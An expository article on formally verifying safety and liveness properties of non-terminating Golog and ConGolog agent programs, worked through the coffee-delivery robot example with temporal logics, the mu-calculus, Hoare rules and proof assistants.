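# Verifying temporal properties of non-terminating Golog programs

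## Agent programs that run forever

Golog, which dates from 1997, is a programming language for controlling robots and other agents. A Golog program has ordinary conditionals, loops and procedures, but its elementary instructions are actions in the world, such as picking up a cup. The programmer describes those actions separately, in a logical theory that specifies when each one is possible and what it changes. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2000), in *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus*, extended Golog with concurrent processes and with events outside the agent's control. They present it as an alternative to planning in which the robot's interpreter searches for a legal way of executing a program, rather than for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The programmer decides how much choice to leave to the interpreter.

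Many of these programs never finish. A robot that delivers coffee in an office must keep running because someone may always ask for another cup, so its program can't be judged by whether it ends with the right result. The relevant questions are about what holds while it runs, such as whether every request is eventually served or whether the robot could go on forever without serving anyone. Verifying the program means proving such properties of its possible executions, preferably before the robot is deployed.

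The coffee robot is the standard example in this field. It comes from a 1997 workshop manuscript by De Giacomo, Ternovska and Reiter, which was published in a journal only in 2019, as *Non-terminating processes in the situation calculus*. By their account, it was the first work to verify possibly non-terminating programs in the situation calculus, the logic of change on which Golog is based. Claßen and Lakemeyer (2008) simplified the example in *A Logic for Non-Terminating Golog Programs* and used it to illustrate an automated method that works directly on the program and its axioms. Their version appears below.

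### Situations, fluents and axioms

In the situation calculus every change results from a named action. The constant S₀ stands for the initial situation, in which nothing has happened yet, and do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. So the term

    do(bringCoffee(Sue), do(pickupCoffee, S₀))

denotes the history in which the robot first picked up a coffee and then brought it to Sue. A situation is a whole history and not a snapshot of the office. If two different sequences of actions leave the office in exactly the same state, they are still two situations.

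A fluent is a predicate or function whose value can change from one situation to the next. The coffee robot needs two. HoldingCoffee is true when the robot has a cup in its hand, and queue is a function whose value is the current list of unserved requests. There are five actions:

| Action | Possible when | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| requestCoffee(p) | the queue is not full | person p joins the end of the queue |
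| selectRequest(p) | p is first in the queue | p leaves the queue |
| pickupCoffee | the robot holds no coffee | the robot holds coffee |
| bringCoffee(p) | the robot holds coffee | the robot holds no coffee |
| wait | always | nothing |

The queue has room for a fixed number k of requests. Claßen and Lakemeyer write its value as a term list(p₁, …, pₖ), with a special name e in each empty position. For k = 3, list(Sue, Bill, e) is a queue in which Sue is first, Bill is second, and one place is free. A new request overwrites the first e, and selecting a request moves the others forward one place. Because k is fixed, a first-order formula can express that the queue is full or that p is at its head. The 1997 robot has a queue of up to 100 requests, which De Giacomo and his co-authors define recursively, using second-order logic.

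Claßen and Lakemeyer use ES, a variant of the situation calculus that replaces situation terms with two operators. The formula [a]φ means that φ holds after action a, and □φ means that φ holds after any sequence of actions. ES also has a fixed, countably infinite set of names for objects, and a statement about all objects applies to everything with one of these names.

The description of a domain in this language is a basic action theory, and it has three parts. One is the initial database, a finite set of sentences about the starting situation; for the robot these are ¬HoldingCoffee and Empty(queue). Another is the precondition axiom, which collects the middle column of the table. Its case for delivering a cup comes to

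    □ Poss(bringCoffee(p)) ≡ HoldingCoffee

where Poss(a) means that action a is possible. Nothing here restricts deliveries to people who have asked for coffee: the robot may bring a cup to anyone, as far as the axioms go, and it is the program that will tie the delivery to the request.

The third part has one successor state axiom for each fluent. For HoldingCoffee it is

    □ [a]HoldingCoffee ≡ a = pickupCoffee ∨ (HoldingCoffee ∧ ¬∃p. a = bringCoffee(p))

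Under this axiom, the robot is holding coffee after an action a exactly if a was the pickup, or if it was already holding coffee and a was not a delivery. Raymond Reiter introduced axioms of this form to address the frame problem. A naive theory needs a separate axiom for every fluent that an action leaves unchanged (for example, waiting does not empty the queue). De Giacomo and colleagues put the number of these at around 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents. Reiter's form replaces them with F axioms, but it relies on a completeness assumption, that the programmer has listed every way in which each fluent can change. If the real robot sometimes drops the cup, the axiom is false for that robot, and a proof that relies on the axiom does not apply to it.

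### Regression

A successor state axiom defines the value of a fluent after an action in terms of values before it. Regression uses the axiom to rewrite a formula about the situation after the action as an equivalent formula about the situation before it. Nearly every verification method for Golog depends on regression.

Take the question whether the robot is holding coffee after Bill has sent a request, which is the formula [requestCoffee(Bill)]HoldingCoffee. Putting requestCoffee(Bill) for a in the right-hand side of the axiom gives

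    requestCoffee(Bill) = pickupCoffee ∨ (HoldingCoffee ∧ ¬∃p. requestCoffee(Bill) = bringCoffee(p))

The theory assumes that actions with different names are different, so the equation on the left and the one under the quantifier are both false. This leaves HoldingCoffee, which means that the robot holds coffee after Bill's request exactly if it held coffee before. The same substitution gives "true" for the action pickupCoffee and "false" for bringCoffee(Sue).

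Steps can be chained. Suppose the robot picks up a coffee for Sue and Bill's request then comes in. Can the robot still deliver?

    [pickupCoffee][requestCoffee(Bill)] Poss(bringCoffee(Sue))

The precondition axiom turns Poss(bringCoffee(Sue)) into HoldingCoffee. Regressing that through Bill's request leaves it unchanged, and then regressing it through the pickup gives "true". So the delivery is possible whatever the initial situation. In general, if α is a sentence whose only operators are of the form [t] for single actions t, and R[α] is the result of fully regressing it, then the whole theory entails α if and only if the initial database alone entails R[α].

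However, the formula must specify how many actions lie between the start and the moment in question, and an infinite loop does not fix that number. Claßen and Lakemeyer's algorithm, which searches a graph of the program, has to regress repeatedly until it finds nothing new, and sometimes it never reaches that point.

### The robot's program

Claßen and Lakemeyer build programs from seven constructs, essentially those of ConGolog without its procedures:

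- t, a single action;
- φ?, a test that the formula φ holds now;
- δ₁; δ₂, one program and then the other;
- δ₁ | δ₂, either of the two;
- πx.δ, the pick operator: choose some object for x and run δ with it;
- δ₁ || δ₂, both programs at once, with their actions interleaved in any order;
- δ\*, the program δ repeated any number of times, including none.

The familiar control structures are abbreviations. "If φ then δ₁ else δ₂" stands for (φ?; δ₁) | (¬φ?; δ₂), a choice in which only one branch can get past its test. "While φ do δ" stands for (φ?; δ)\*; ¬φ?, and "loop δ" is a while loop whose condition is always true. With these, the robot's program is short:

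    loop:
      if ¬Empty(queue)
        then πp. selectRequest(p); pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p)
        else wait

Although the program uses the pick operator to select a customer, the robot has no choice, because the precondition of selectRequest(p) allows only the person at the head of the queue. Other programs do leave the robot a choice. *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs* (Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2014) uses a robot that clears dirty dishes from an office and picks a room to visit in each round. Nothing in the program determines which room it picks, or even requires that the room contain a dirty dish. Anyone verifying that program has to decide whether a property should hold for every way of choosing or only for some.

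### Steps and runs

The original definition of Golog gives each program δ a relation Do(δ, s, s′), which holds if some complete execution of δ leads from situation s to situation s′. For the coffee robot this relation is empty because no execution of its program is ever complete. Statements about what holds after the program are then vacuously true, including "After the coffee program, the building is on fire."

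So the definition has to follow the program one step at a time. A configuration is a pair (δ, z) of the program δ that remains to be run and the sequence z of actions done so far. A step leads from one configuration to another by performing one action, and a small set of rules fixes which steps exist. For a sequence there are two, where z·n is the history z with the action n added:

    (δ₁; δ₂, z) → (γ; δ₂, z·n)    if (δ₁, z) → (γ, z·n)
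    (δ₁; δ₂, z) → (δ′, z·n)       if (δ₁, z) is final and (δ₂, z) → (δ′, z·n)

Either the first part makes a step and leaves some remainder γ to finish before δ₂, or the first part may stop here and the second part makes the step. "Final" means that the program may legally end in this configuration. A single action still to be done is never final, an iteration δ\* always is, a sequence is final if both its parts are, and a test φ? is final exactly if φ holds at that moment. The rule for the pick operator is

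    (πx.δ, z) → (δ′, z·n)    if, for some object m, (δ with m in place of x, z) → (δ′, z·n)

The selected object becomes part of the program text. After the robot selects Sue's request, the remaining program is pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(Sue), followed by the loop again.

Every step is an action, since no rule lets a test make a step. In φ?; t, the test is final if φ holds, and the second sequence rule then allows t, so the test is a condition on the next action. Preconditions work the same way. Claßen and Lakemeyer put the test Poss(t)? before each action t in the program, while Zarrieß and Claßen (2014), in *On the Decidability of Verifying LTL Properties of Golog Programs*, write the condition into the step rule for actions.

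ConGolog as first published and the 1997 manuscript both treat a test as a separate step that leaves the situation unchanged. If something else is running at the same time, a request can then arrive after the robot finds the queue empty but before it starts to wait. In *Verifying ConGolog Programs on Bounded Situation Calculus Theories* (2016), De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues follow Claßen and Lakemeyer in not making a test a separate step, and note that such interleaving then cannot occur. For an idle robot, the 1997 program has an empty test, "True?", where the later one has wait. Under the newer rules, the empty test would give the robot no step to take while the queue is empty.

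A run is a sequence of steps from the initial configuration. Claßen and Lakemeyer allow finite runs, which end in a final configuration, and infinite runs, which never reach one. The coffee loop has only infinite runs because "loop" abbreviates a program that ends in a test for falsity, and that test is never final.

An execution that gets stuck belongs to neither kind. The program `pickupCoffee; pickupCoffee` blocks after one action because the robot already has a cup. Under this definition the program has no runs, so every claim about all of its runs is trivially true, including the claim that the robot is safe. Zarrieß and Claßen avoid this problem by adding two artificial actions, one that repeats forever after a program finishes and one that repeats forever after it fails. This makes all runs infinite, and a fluent records the failure so that properties can refer to it.

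### Requests as a second program

The robot does not control requestCoffee. Actions of this sort, which happen in the environment, are exogenous actions, and Claßen and Lakemeyer mark them with one more axiom:

    □ Exo(a) ≡ ∃p. a = requestCoffee(p)

They then write the environment as a program too. It is the loop πa. Exo(a)?; a, which forever picks some exogenous action and does it. In place of the robot's program alone they verify the two programs interleaved, and at each point the next action may come from either side. Here is the beginning of one possible run, with k = 2:

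| Action | What remains of the robot's program | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | the loop | list(e, e) |
| requestCoffee(Sue) | the loop | list(Sue, e) |
| selectRequest(Sue) | pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(Sue); the loop | list(e, e) |
| requestCoffee(Bill) | pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(Sue); the loop | list(Bill, e) |
| pickupCoffee | bringCoffee(Sue); the loop | list(Bill, e) |
| bringCoffee(Sue) | the loop | list(Bill, e) |

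In the 1997 manuscript, De Giacomo and colleagues instead handle requests by adding a clause to the definition of a step. The clause lets an exogenous action occur in any configuration without changing the program, and they allow further axioms about when such actions may occur. The two-program version doesn't change the language definition, and a method that can verify interleaved programs can verify the robot together with its surroundings.

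The interleaving rules do not guarantee that both the people and the robot get to act. If the queue were unbounded, people could keep requesting coffee forever while the robot never moved, and the claim that every request is eventually served would be false in this model. With room for k requests, at most k can arrive in a row, after which requestCoffee is impossible and the robot must act next. The bound therefore serves as a fairness assumption. It also assumes that nobody in the office can ask for coffee while the queue is full.

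Interleaving can represent activities that overlap in time. The chapter *Time, Concurrency, and Processes* of Reiter's 2001 textbook does this by splitting an activity that takes time into an instantaneous start and an instantaneous end. Walking and chewing gum can then overlap in any way, except that none of their starts and ends can coincide. The 1997 robot's walk is split this way, into startGo and endGo, so a request can reach it in the corridor. In the 2008 version, bringCoffee(p) is one indivisible action, so requests can arrive before or after the trip but not during it.

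### Model checking and infinitely many states

Outside the Golog literature, the usual way to verify a system that runs forever is model checking. The user describes the system as a finite set of states and transitions, and writes the desired property in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". An algorithm then searches all reachable states to decide whether the property holds. The search ends because there are finitely many states. Engineers have successfully used mature model-checking tools on circuit designs and communication protocols.

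A Golog program gives such an algorithm infinitely many states to work through. In the transition system that Zarrieß and Claßen define, each state consists of a possible world, a history and a remaining program, and each component can take infinitely many values. Histories only grow, so no state ever recurs, even if the robot does nothing but wait. The pick operator can produce infinitely many remaining programs, because bringCoffee(Sue) and bringCoffee(Bill) count as different programs and the supply of names is infinite. The queue also has infinitely many possible contents, even with only two places.

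The initial database determines which worlds are possible, and it may leave some facts open. For the coffee robot it settles both fluents, but without the sentence Empty(queue) the robot could start with any queue. For the dish robot, we might know that some room contains a dirty dish but not which room. De Giacomo et al. call incomplete knowledge of the initial state "the normal situation in robotics". The logical approach can handle this because an entailment from the axioms must hold in every world that satisfies them. A model checker starts from given initial states, and here there may be infinitely many.

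One could make the problem finite by fixing the list of employees. With n people and a queue of length k, there are 1 + n + n² + … + nᵏ possible queues if people may ask more than once. For fifty people and five places that is about 319 million, not counting the rest of the robot's state, and the result would hold only for those fifty people in that office. Much of that work would be redundant, since the robot behaves the same way whoever is waiting. Claßen and Lakemeyer also object to the translation itself, because doing it by hand invites mistakes and doing it automatically loses the quantifiers ("some person", "every request") for which people choose a language like Golog. They would rather verify the program in the formalism it was written in, which requires a way to state properties of infinite runs in the same logic.

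## Stating what must hold while the program runs

Claßen and Lakemeyer's logic, ESG, extends ES in two ways. The first is that a whole program may stand where ES allows only a single action, so that [δ]α means that α holds after every complete execution of δ. This is a postcondition, the usual form of correctness statement for a program that ends. An infinite loop, written δω, has no complete execution, and so, just as with the relation Do,

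    [δω]α

is true for every formula α. The dual form ⟨δ⟩α, which means that some complete execution of δ ends with α true, is false for every α if δ is such a loop.

The second extension concerns what happens along the way. The formula δφ means that φ holds on all runs of δ, finite or infinite, and ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩φ means that φ holds on at least one. Here φ may contain temporal operators, which refer to later points of the same run:

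- Xφ: there is a next action, and φ holds after it;
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later point, and φ holds at every point before that;
- Fφ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later point, which is short for ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is a formula that is always true;
- Gφ ("always"): φ holds from now on, which is short for ¬F¬φ.

The predicate Occ(t) is true if t was the last action. The coffee robot example needs it because the fluents do not record the last action. After a delivery, HoldingCoffee is false, but no fluent records who got the cup.

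The ES operator □ becomes an abbreviation in this logic. The program πa.a performs an arbitrary action, and □φ stands for (πa.a)ωGφ. The formula □φ therefore covers every sequence of actions, whereas δGφ covers only those that δ can produce.

### The coffee robot's requirements as formulas

Let δ be the robot's program interleaved with the program that generates requests, with a precondition test before each action. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For this robot, one such property is that nobody gets a coffee without first having been at the head of the queue and selected:

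    ∀p. δ ¬( ¬Occ(selectRequest(p)) U Occ(bringCoffee(p)) )

The part in parentheses describes a run in which the robot brings p a coffee without having selected p earlier. The formula rules out such runs. Because the axioms alone allow them, a proof of this property has to use the program. The formula covers only p's first delivery. To cover later ones, one adds the requirement that after each delivery to p the same condition holds again from the next step on.

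A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Claßen and Lakemeyer's example is that the robot eventually selects every request:

    δ G( Occ(requestCoffee(p)) ⊃ F Occ(selectRequest(p)) )

The variable p is free, so the formula must hold for every value of p. A short history, such as pickupCoffee followed by bringCoffee(Sue), can refute the safety property. No finite history can refute the liveness property, because the selection may still happen later.

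The formula is slightly weaker than its English version. If Sue asks twice before the robot gets to her, a single selection afterwards makes the formula true for both requests, so a robot that threw away duplicate requests would also satisfy it. The coffee robot's queue does lead it to select Sue twice, but the formula does not require this.

Their other example is that possibly the robot never selects any request:

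    ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ G ¬∃p Occ(selectRequest(p))

Both of their formulas are true of the coffee robot. They are compatible because nobody has to ask for coffee. On the run where nobody does, the robot waits forever and makes no selection, but no request is left unserved.

### Why nobody waits forever

The liveness proof needs no separate assumption that the robot gets its turn, because the bound on the queue ensures it. The proof must still show that the robot always has an action available when its turn comes. This holds because the robot selects only when the queue is non-empty, holds no cup when it comes to pick one up, and holds one when it comes to deliver.

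We can calculate an upper bound on Sue's wait. Suppose her request lands in place j of a queue with k places. The robot may still have two actions left from its current round. It then needs three for each of the j − 1 people ahead of her and one to select her, which makes at most 3j actions. Meanwhile, at most k − 1 new requests can arrive, because k − j places are free and each of the j − 1 earlier selections frees one more. Since j is at most k, the robot selects her within 4k − 1 actions, or seven for a queue with two places. The operator F does not express this bound, since "eventually" is true however long she waits.

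With an unlimited queue, the liveness formula is false because an endless stream of requests can keep the robot from ever acting. The formula for the idle robot is still true, but two kinds of run now satisfy it, those in which nobody asks for coffee and those in which everyone asks but nobody gets any. To test for the second kind, one can use the formula ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩(F∃p Occ(requestCoffee(p)) ∧ G¬∃p Occ(selectRequest(p))), which is false for the bounded queue and true for the unlimited one.

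One can repair the liveness property for the unlimited queue by making fairness an explicit condition:

    δ ( GF ∃a( Occ(a) ∧ ¬Exo(a) )  ⊃  G( Occ(requestCoffee(p)) ⊃ F Occ(selectRequest(p)) ) )

GF means "again and again, without end", so the condition holds on exactly the runs where the robot acts infinitely often. On those runs, it works through the finitely many people ahead of Sue and reaches her. But the new formula is weaker because it requires nothing of runs where the robot's process stops being scheduled, so anyone relying on it has to guarantee by other means that this doesn't happen.

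In the 1997 manuscript, De Giacomo and colleagues use "fairness" differently. They apply it to the liveness property itself, since a robot that serves the queue in order treats its customers fairly. They also add an axiom to ensure that customers get a turn. It requires that from every configuration the program can reach, each way of continuing leads, after finitely many steps, to a situation in which somebody can ask for coffee. Without this axiom, their model would allow an office in which requests become impossible for good, and every claim about serving requests would then be easy to satisfy.

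### One run at a time, or many

The standard languages for such properties in model checking are LTL (linear temporal logic), CTL (computation tree logic) and CTL\*, which contains both. To use them for Golog, one replaces their propositional symbols with first-order sentences about the current situation, such as "some room contains a dirty dish".

An LTL formula is built from such sentences using the Boolean connectives, X and U, and is true or false of a single run. Zarrieß and Claßen call a formula valid in a program if all runs satisfy it and satisfiable if at least one does. A formula is valid exactly if its negation is not satisfiable, so a procedure for one question also answers the other. CTL adds the path quantifiers A ("on all runs from here") and E ("on some run from here"), and requires one of them directly before every temporal operator. CTL formulas can therefore express conditions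 on the different ways a run could continue from a given point.

The difference shows in the requirement that, whatever has happened so far, the queue can still become empty. In CTL this is

    AG EF Empty(queue)

The coffee robot satisfies it, because people may stop asking and the robot then works through the queue. No LTL formula expresses the same thing. An LTL formula that is valid in a program holds on each of its runs separately, so it remains valid in any program that has only some of those runs. Take a queue with two places and this program:

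    (πp. requestCoffee(p)); (πp. requestCoffee(p));
    loop:
      πp. selectRequest(p); (πq. requestCoffee(q)); pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p)

Each of its runs is also a run of the coffee robot among customers. In these runs, though, two people ask before the robot moves, and a new request replaces each one the robot selects, so the queue never empties again. The CTL formula is true of the larger set of runs but false of the smaller one, which cannot happen with an LTL formula.

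CTL, in turn, cannot express the liveness property with the fairness condition. It can require the robot to act infinitely often on every run, but it cannot demand service only on the runs where this happens, because the condition and the demand would have to refer to the same run. For CTL\*, Zarrieß and Claßen, in *Verifying CTL∗ Properties of GOLOG Programs over Local-Effect Actions*, use two kinds of formula. State formulas are first-order sentences, their Boolean combinations, and EΨ, where Ψ is a path formula. Path formulas combine state formulas with X, U and the connectives, without a quantifier before each operator. One requirement can then contain both the fairness condition and AG EF Empty(queue).

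The part of ESG for which Claßen and Lakemeyer give an algorithm resembles CTL, with ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ in the place of E: each X, U or G must come directly after a program operator. The formula for the idle robot has this form. The liveness property does not, because its F stands inside G without a program operator of its own. It would be natural to give it one, but an inner ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ behaves differently from an inner E. E continues with whatever remains of the program, whereas ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ starts δ again from its beginning in the current situation. So the formula

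    δ G ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ F Empty(queue)

is false for the coffee robot, although AG EF Empty(queue) is true. Consider the moment when the robot is carrying Bill's coffee and Sue is in the queue. A fresh copy of the program would select Sue and then try to pick up a second cup, which is impossible. Soon the queue is full and nothing can happen. From that moment the fresh program has no runs, so no formula with ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ in front can be true there. The restart is useful if one wants to ask what a different program could achieve from a given point, but it makes this fragment a poor substitute for nested CTL.

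### Runs that end or get stuck

LTL and CTL\* normally assume that every run is infinite. The two artificial actions with which Zarrieß and Claßen extend finished and failed runs are ε and f. Both are always possible, and the fluents Term and Fail record them:

    □ [a]Term ≡ a = ε ∨ Term
    □ [a]Fail ≡ a = f ∨ Fail

When a configuration is final, the program may perform ε, after which the empty program remains. The empty program is also final, so ε repeats forever. When a configuration is not final and has no step, only f can happen. It leaves the remaining program unchanged, so f repeats forever. Each fluent stays true once it becomes true.

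The program `pickupCoffee; pickupCoffee`, which has no runs under the ESG definition, now has the run pickupCoffee, f, f, f, … A claim such as "the robot never brings coffee to the wrong person" is still true of the program, but now because it holds on this run, not because there are no runs to check. AG¬Fail is false, as it should be. It therefore makes sense to verify AG¬Fail alongside any safety property, since a robot that can do nothing can still satisfy the safety property.

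However, Fail becomes true only when the whole program is stuck. Suppose a faulty robot tries to pick up a second cup while the queue is unlimited. The robot's part of the program is stuck, but requests can still arrive, so the program always has a next step and never performs f. AG¬Fail is therefore true even though the robot has stopped for good. With a bounded queue, requests would stop arriving after at most k steps and Fail would become true.

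### Least and greatest fixpoints

De Giacomo and colleagues use a version of the mu-calculus for ConGolog. Its basic formulas are the symbol Final, which is true if the program may stop at this point, and first-order sentences about the current situation. For single steps, ⟨−⟩Φ means that some next configuration satisfies Φ, and [−]Φ means that all next configurations do. The mu-calculus has no built-in "always" or "eventually", so properties of longer stretches of a run are expressed with the fixpoint operators μ and ν.

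The formula μZ.Φ denotes the smallest set Z of configurations for which Z and Φ are the same set, and νZ.Φ denotes the largest. For this to make sense, Z must occur in Φ under an even number of negations. As an example, take

    μZ. Empty(queue) ∨ ⟨−⟩Z

for the coffee robot with a queue of two places. It is enough to know whether the robot is at the start of its loop, about to pick up a cup, or about to deliver one, and whether the queue holds zero, one or two requests. That makes nine kinds of configuration. To compute the least fixpoint, begin with the empty set and apply the formula repeatedly:

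1. The first application gives the three kinds with an empty queue.
2. The second adds the configurations from which one step leads into that set. There is one kind, in which the robot is at the start of its loop with one request waiting, because selecting that request empties the queue.
3. The third adds the kind in which the robot is about to deliver a cup with one request waiting, because delivery takes it to the start of the loop.

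Each further application adds one more kind. After the seventh, the set contains all nine kinds, and the eighth changes nothing. So the queue can become empty from every configuration, and the formula means the same as EF Empty(queue). If [−] replaces ⟨−⟩, the computation stops after the first application, because every configuration with a non-empty queue has some next step after which the queue is still non-empty. The robot therefore cannot force the queue to become empty as long as people keep making requests.

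A greatest fixpoint instead begins with all configurations and removes those that fail the formula, then those from which a step can lead to a removed one, and so on. This suits safety properties, where a configuration is acceptable unless a path from it leads to something bad. It does not suit "eventually". The formula νZ. Empty(queue) ∨ ⟨−⟩Z is true wherever the program can run forever, even if the queue never empties, because the goal can be put off at every step.

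The table below gives the formulas for four common requirements, next to their counterparts in CTL\* with Term. Here φ is a first-order sentence about the current situation.

| Requirement | Mu-calculus | CTL\* with Term |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: φ always holds | νZ. φ ∧ [−]Z | AG φ |
| The program can terminate | μZ. Final ∨ ⟨−⟩Z | EF Term |
| The program terminates on all runs | μZ. Final ∨ [−]Z | AF Term |
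| Partial correctness: if the program terminates, φ holds then | νZ. (Final ⊃ φ) ∧ [−]Z | AG(Term ⊃ φ) |

A program is totally correct if it is partially correct and terminates on all runs. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the mu-calculus subsumes LTL, CTL and CTL\*. However, Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues proved in *On First-Order µ-Calculus over Situation Calculus Action Theories* that the mu-calculus no longer captures LTL once formulas can follow an object from one situation to the next.

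The two formulas for guaranteed termination do not quite agree. If a configuration has no next step, [−]Z is true there whatever Z is, so a program that gets stuck counts as one that terminates. For `pickupCoffee; pickupCoffee` the mu-calculus formula for termination on all runs is true, and the one for possible termination is false. The corresponding formula in the 1997 manuscript avoids this by also requiring that a next step exists:

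    μZ. Final ∨ ( ⟨−⟩⊤ ∧ [−]Z )

The corrected formula can still differ from AF Term. Final means that the program may stop, and an iteration such as wait\* may stop at any time, including before its first action, so the formula is true of wait\* at the start. AF Term is false of wait\*, since the robot may also choose to wait forever.

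## Proofs by hand and with theorem provers

In the 1997 manuscript, De Giacomo and colleagues express the program, the axioms and the property in one language, classical second-order logic. Its formulas can quantify over objects, sets and relations, and also over programs, because they encode programs as terms. Verifying a program then means proving a theorem, and the hard part is finding the proof. By their account, nobody had an effective technique for this at the time, except where the set of objects was finite and known in advance.

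### Induction on the steps of the coffee program

Second-order definitions come with their own proof methods. The relation Trans\* connects a configuration to every configuration that the program can reach from it. De Giacomo and colleagues define it as the smallest relation that connects each configuration to itself and is closed under adding one more step. Because Trans\* is the smallest such relation, it supports proofs by induction. To prove that all reachable configurations have some property P, it is enough to show that the first one has P and that every step preserves it.

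Greatest fixpoints have a matching principle called coinduction. To prove that a configuration belongs to a greatest fixpoint, one finds a set that contains it and shows that each member of the set satisfies the fixpoint's condition when the set is substituted for the variable.

The manuscript states three properties of the coffee program: it never reaches a final configuration, the robot eventually selects every request, and it is possible that the robot never selects any. It gives no proofs, only remarks such as "easy to see", so the arguments below are reconstructions.

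Take the claim that the program never reaches a final configuration. In the 1997 semantics, where tests are separate steps, a test is never final. The program DeliverCoffee, a while loop with the condition True, abbreviates

    (True?; B)*; ¬True?

where B is the body of the loop. Let P be the property that the remaining program is either DeliverCoffee itself or has the form γ; ¬True? for some γ.

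1. The first configuration has P, since its program is DeliverCoffee.
2. A step from DeliverCoffee is a step from the loop above, which has the form γ; ¬True?.
3. From γ; ¬True?, one possibility is that γ makes a step and leaves γ′; ¬True?, which has P again. The other is that γ is final and ¬True? makes the step. That would require True to be false, so it cannot happen.
4. A coffee request changes the situation and leaves the program as it was.

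So every reachable configuration has P, and none is final because the test at the end is never final. The argument uses no facts about coffee, so it applies to any endless loop of this form, whether or not the robot does anything useful.

The claim that the robot may idle forever needs coinduction. Write W for (True?; B)\* and nil for the empty program, and consider these four remaining programs, all in the initial situation S₀:

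    c₀:  DeliverCoffee
    c₁:  ((nil; B); W); ¬True?
    c₂:  ((nil; True?); W); ¬True?
    c₃:  (nil; W); ¬True?

The program moves from c₀ to c₁ by passing the loop's test, from c₁ to c₂ by finding the queue empty, and from c₂ to c₃ by performing the empty test that represents idling. From c₃ the loop's test leads back to c₁. Each of the four configurations therefore has a next configuration in the set, and none comes directly after a selection, because S₀ is not the result of any action. By coinduction, all four belong to the greatest fixpoint, so the robot can idle forever. On this run the program performs infinitely many tests but no actions, so the situation stays S₀. This is one reason to prefer the later version with an explicit wait.

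The remaining claim is that the robot eventually selects every request. A proof has to show that some number decreases with each step, but the attempt fails at the robot's first errand. The robot starts at the coffee machine, CM, and after selecting a customer it calls Goto(CM), whose first action is startGo(CM, CM). The precondition of startGo requires the two locations to differ, so the robot selects Sue and then cannot move. If anyone may ask for coffee at any time, Bill can make a later request that the robot never selects. The axioms and program as printed in the journal version therefore do not entail the property.

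A small repair is to make Goto do nothing if the robot is already at its destination. The counting argument for the 2008 robot then applies here too, with longer rounds. The mistake remained in a well-known example for more than twenty years, and a proof with every step written out would catch this kind of mistake.

This approach covers infinite runs completely, including liveness, but expresses them indirectly through fixpoints over configurations. A later axiomatization, *Infinite Paths in the Situation Calculus (Extended Version)*, adds infinite paths to the logic, which makes temporal properties of non-terminating programs easier to state.

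### Hoare rules for Golog

Liu (2002), in *A Hoare-Style Proof System for Robot Programs*, considered direct proofs from the second-order definition infeasible in practice, because the formula for even a simple program can be very complicated. She adapted the method that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for ordinary programs. Its basic statement is the triple {Q} δ {R}, which means that if Q holds in an executable situation and a complete execution of δ leads from there to another situation, then R holds in that second situation. For single actions, the triples come from the successor state axioms. For compound programs there is a rule per construct, including these:

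    Sequence:   from {Q} δ₁ {S} and {S} δ₂ {R}, infer {Q} δ₁; δ₂ {R}
    Pick:       from {Q} δ(x) {R}, infer {Q} πx.δ(x) {R}
    Iteration:  from {Q} δ {Q}, infer {Q} δ* {Q}

The pick rule requires that x does not occur free in Q or R. The triple above the line then holds for every x, so it doesn't matter which object the program picks. In the iteration rule, Q is an invariant, so if one round preserves it, any number of rounds does. So for a while loop with condition φ, if {Q ∧ φ} δ {Q} holds, then Q ∧ ¬φ holds when the loop ends.

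Liu's first example is a program for stacking blocks:

    while at least two blocks are on the table:
      πu,v. move(u, v)

The action move(u, v) puts block u on top of block v. The claim is that if some block is on the table at the start, exactly one is on the table when the program ends. The invariant is "some block is on the table". Suppose that x and y are two different blocks on the table and the robot moves u. The move can take only u off the table, and u cannot be both x and y, so x or y is still there. This holds for any u and v, so the pick rule applies, and the loop preserves the invariant. When the loop ends, fewer than two blocks are on the table, and by the invariant at least one is, so there is exactly one.

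The proof does not show that the loop ends. If block A is on B and C is beside them, the robot can move A back and forth between C and B forever. The triple is still true because it states only partial correctness, which holds trivially for a program that cannot end, such as the coffee loop.

The iteration rule is more useful here. The triple {Q} δ\* {Q} means that if Q holds initially, it holds after any number of complete rounds of δ, and therefore at the start of every round of the endless loop. For instance, the body of the 2008 coffee loop preserves ¬HoldingCoffee, so the robot is empty-handed at the start of every round. One can prove some safety properties of endless loops this way, but not liveness properties or anything about a round the robot never finishes. Liu's rules also cover only Golog without concurrency, so they don't apply to programs in which customers can interrupt the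 robot.

Every triple that the system proves is true. Liu proves the converse, that every true triple can be proved, only for programs without procedures. The proof assumes an oracle that supplies every formula that the axioms guarantee in all executable situations. It also assumes that the language can express, for each program and postcondition, the weakest precondition that makes the triple true. The blocks world does not meet this second assumption. A program can build a tower of even height and leave at most one block over. The weakest precondition for ending with exactly one block on the table is then that the number of blocks is even, which the language of blocks cannot express.

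Even where a proof exists, someone has to find the right formula. Liu's second example is a recursive procedure that takes a tower apart and puts its blocks on the table. To prove that every block of the tower ends up there, she has to prove a stronger property that also covers blocks already on the table before the call. Otherwise the proof would not show that the recursive call leaves the blocks already put down where they are.

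### Concurrent agents in a proof assistant

Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2002) mechanized the second-order approach in *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems*. Their specification language, CASL, describes communicating agents. Each agent has a ConGolog program, and the theory also represents the agent's knowledge and goals. An agent knows a formula if the formula holds in every situation the agent considers possible, and messages between agents change their knowledge and goals.

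The verification environment, CASLve, runs on PVS, a proof assistant with a higher-order logic. The user supplies the action theory, the programs and the property, and then directs the proof. PVS checks each step and has automatic strategies for induction, equations and arithmetic. As of 2002, strategies for the situation calculus, such as regression, had been planned but not yet implemented.

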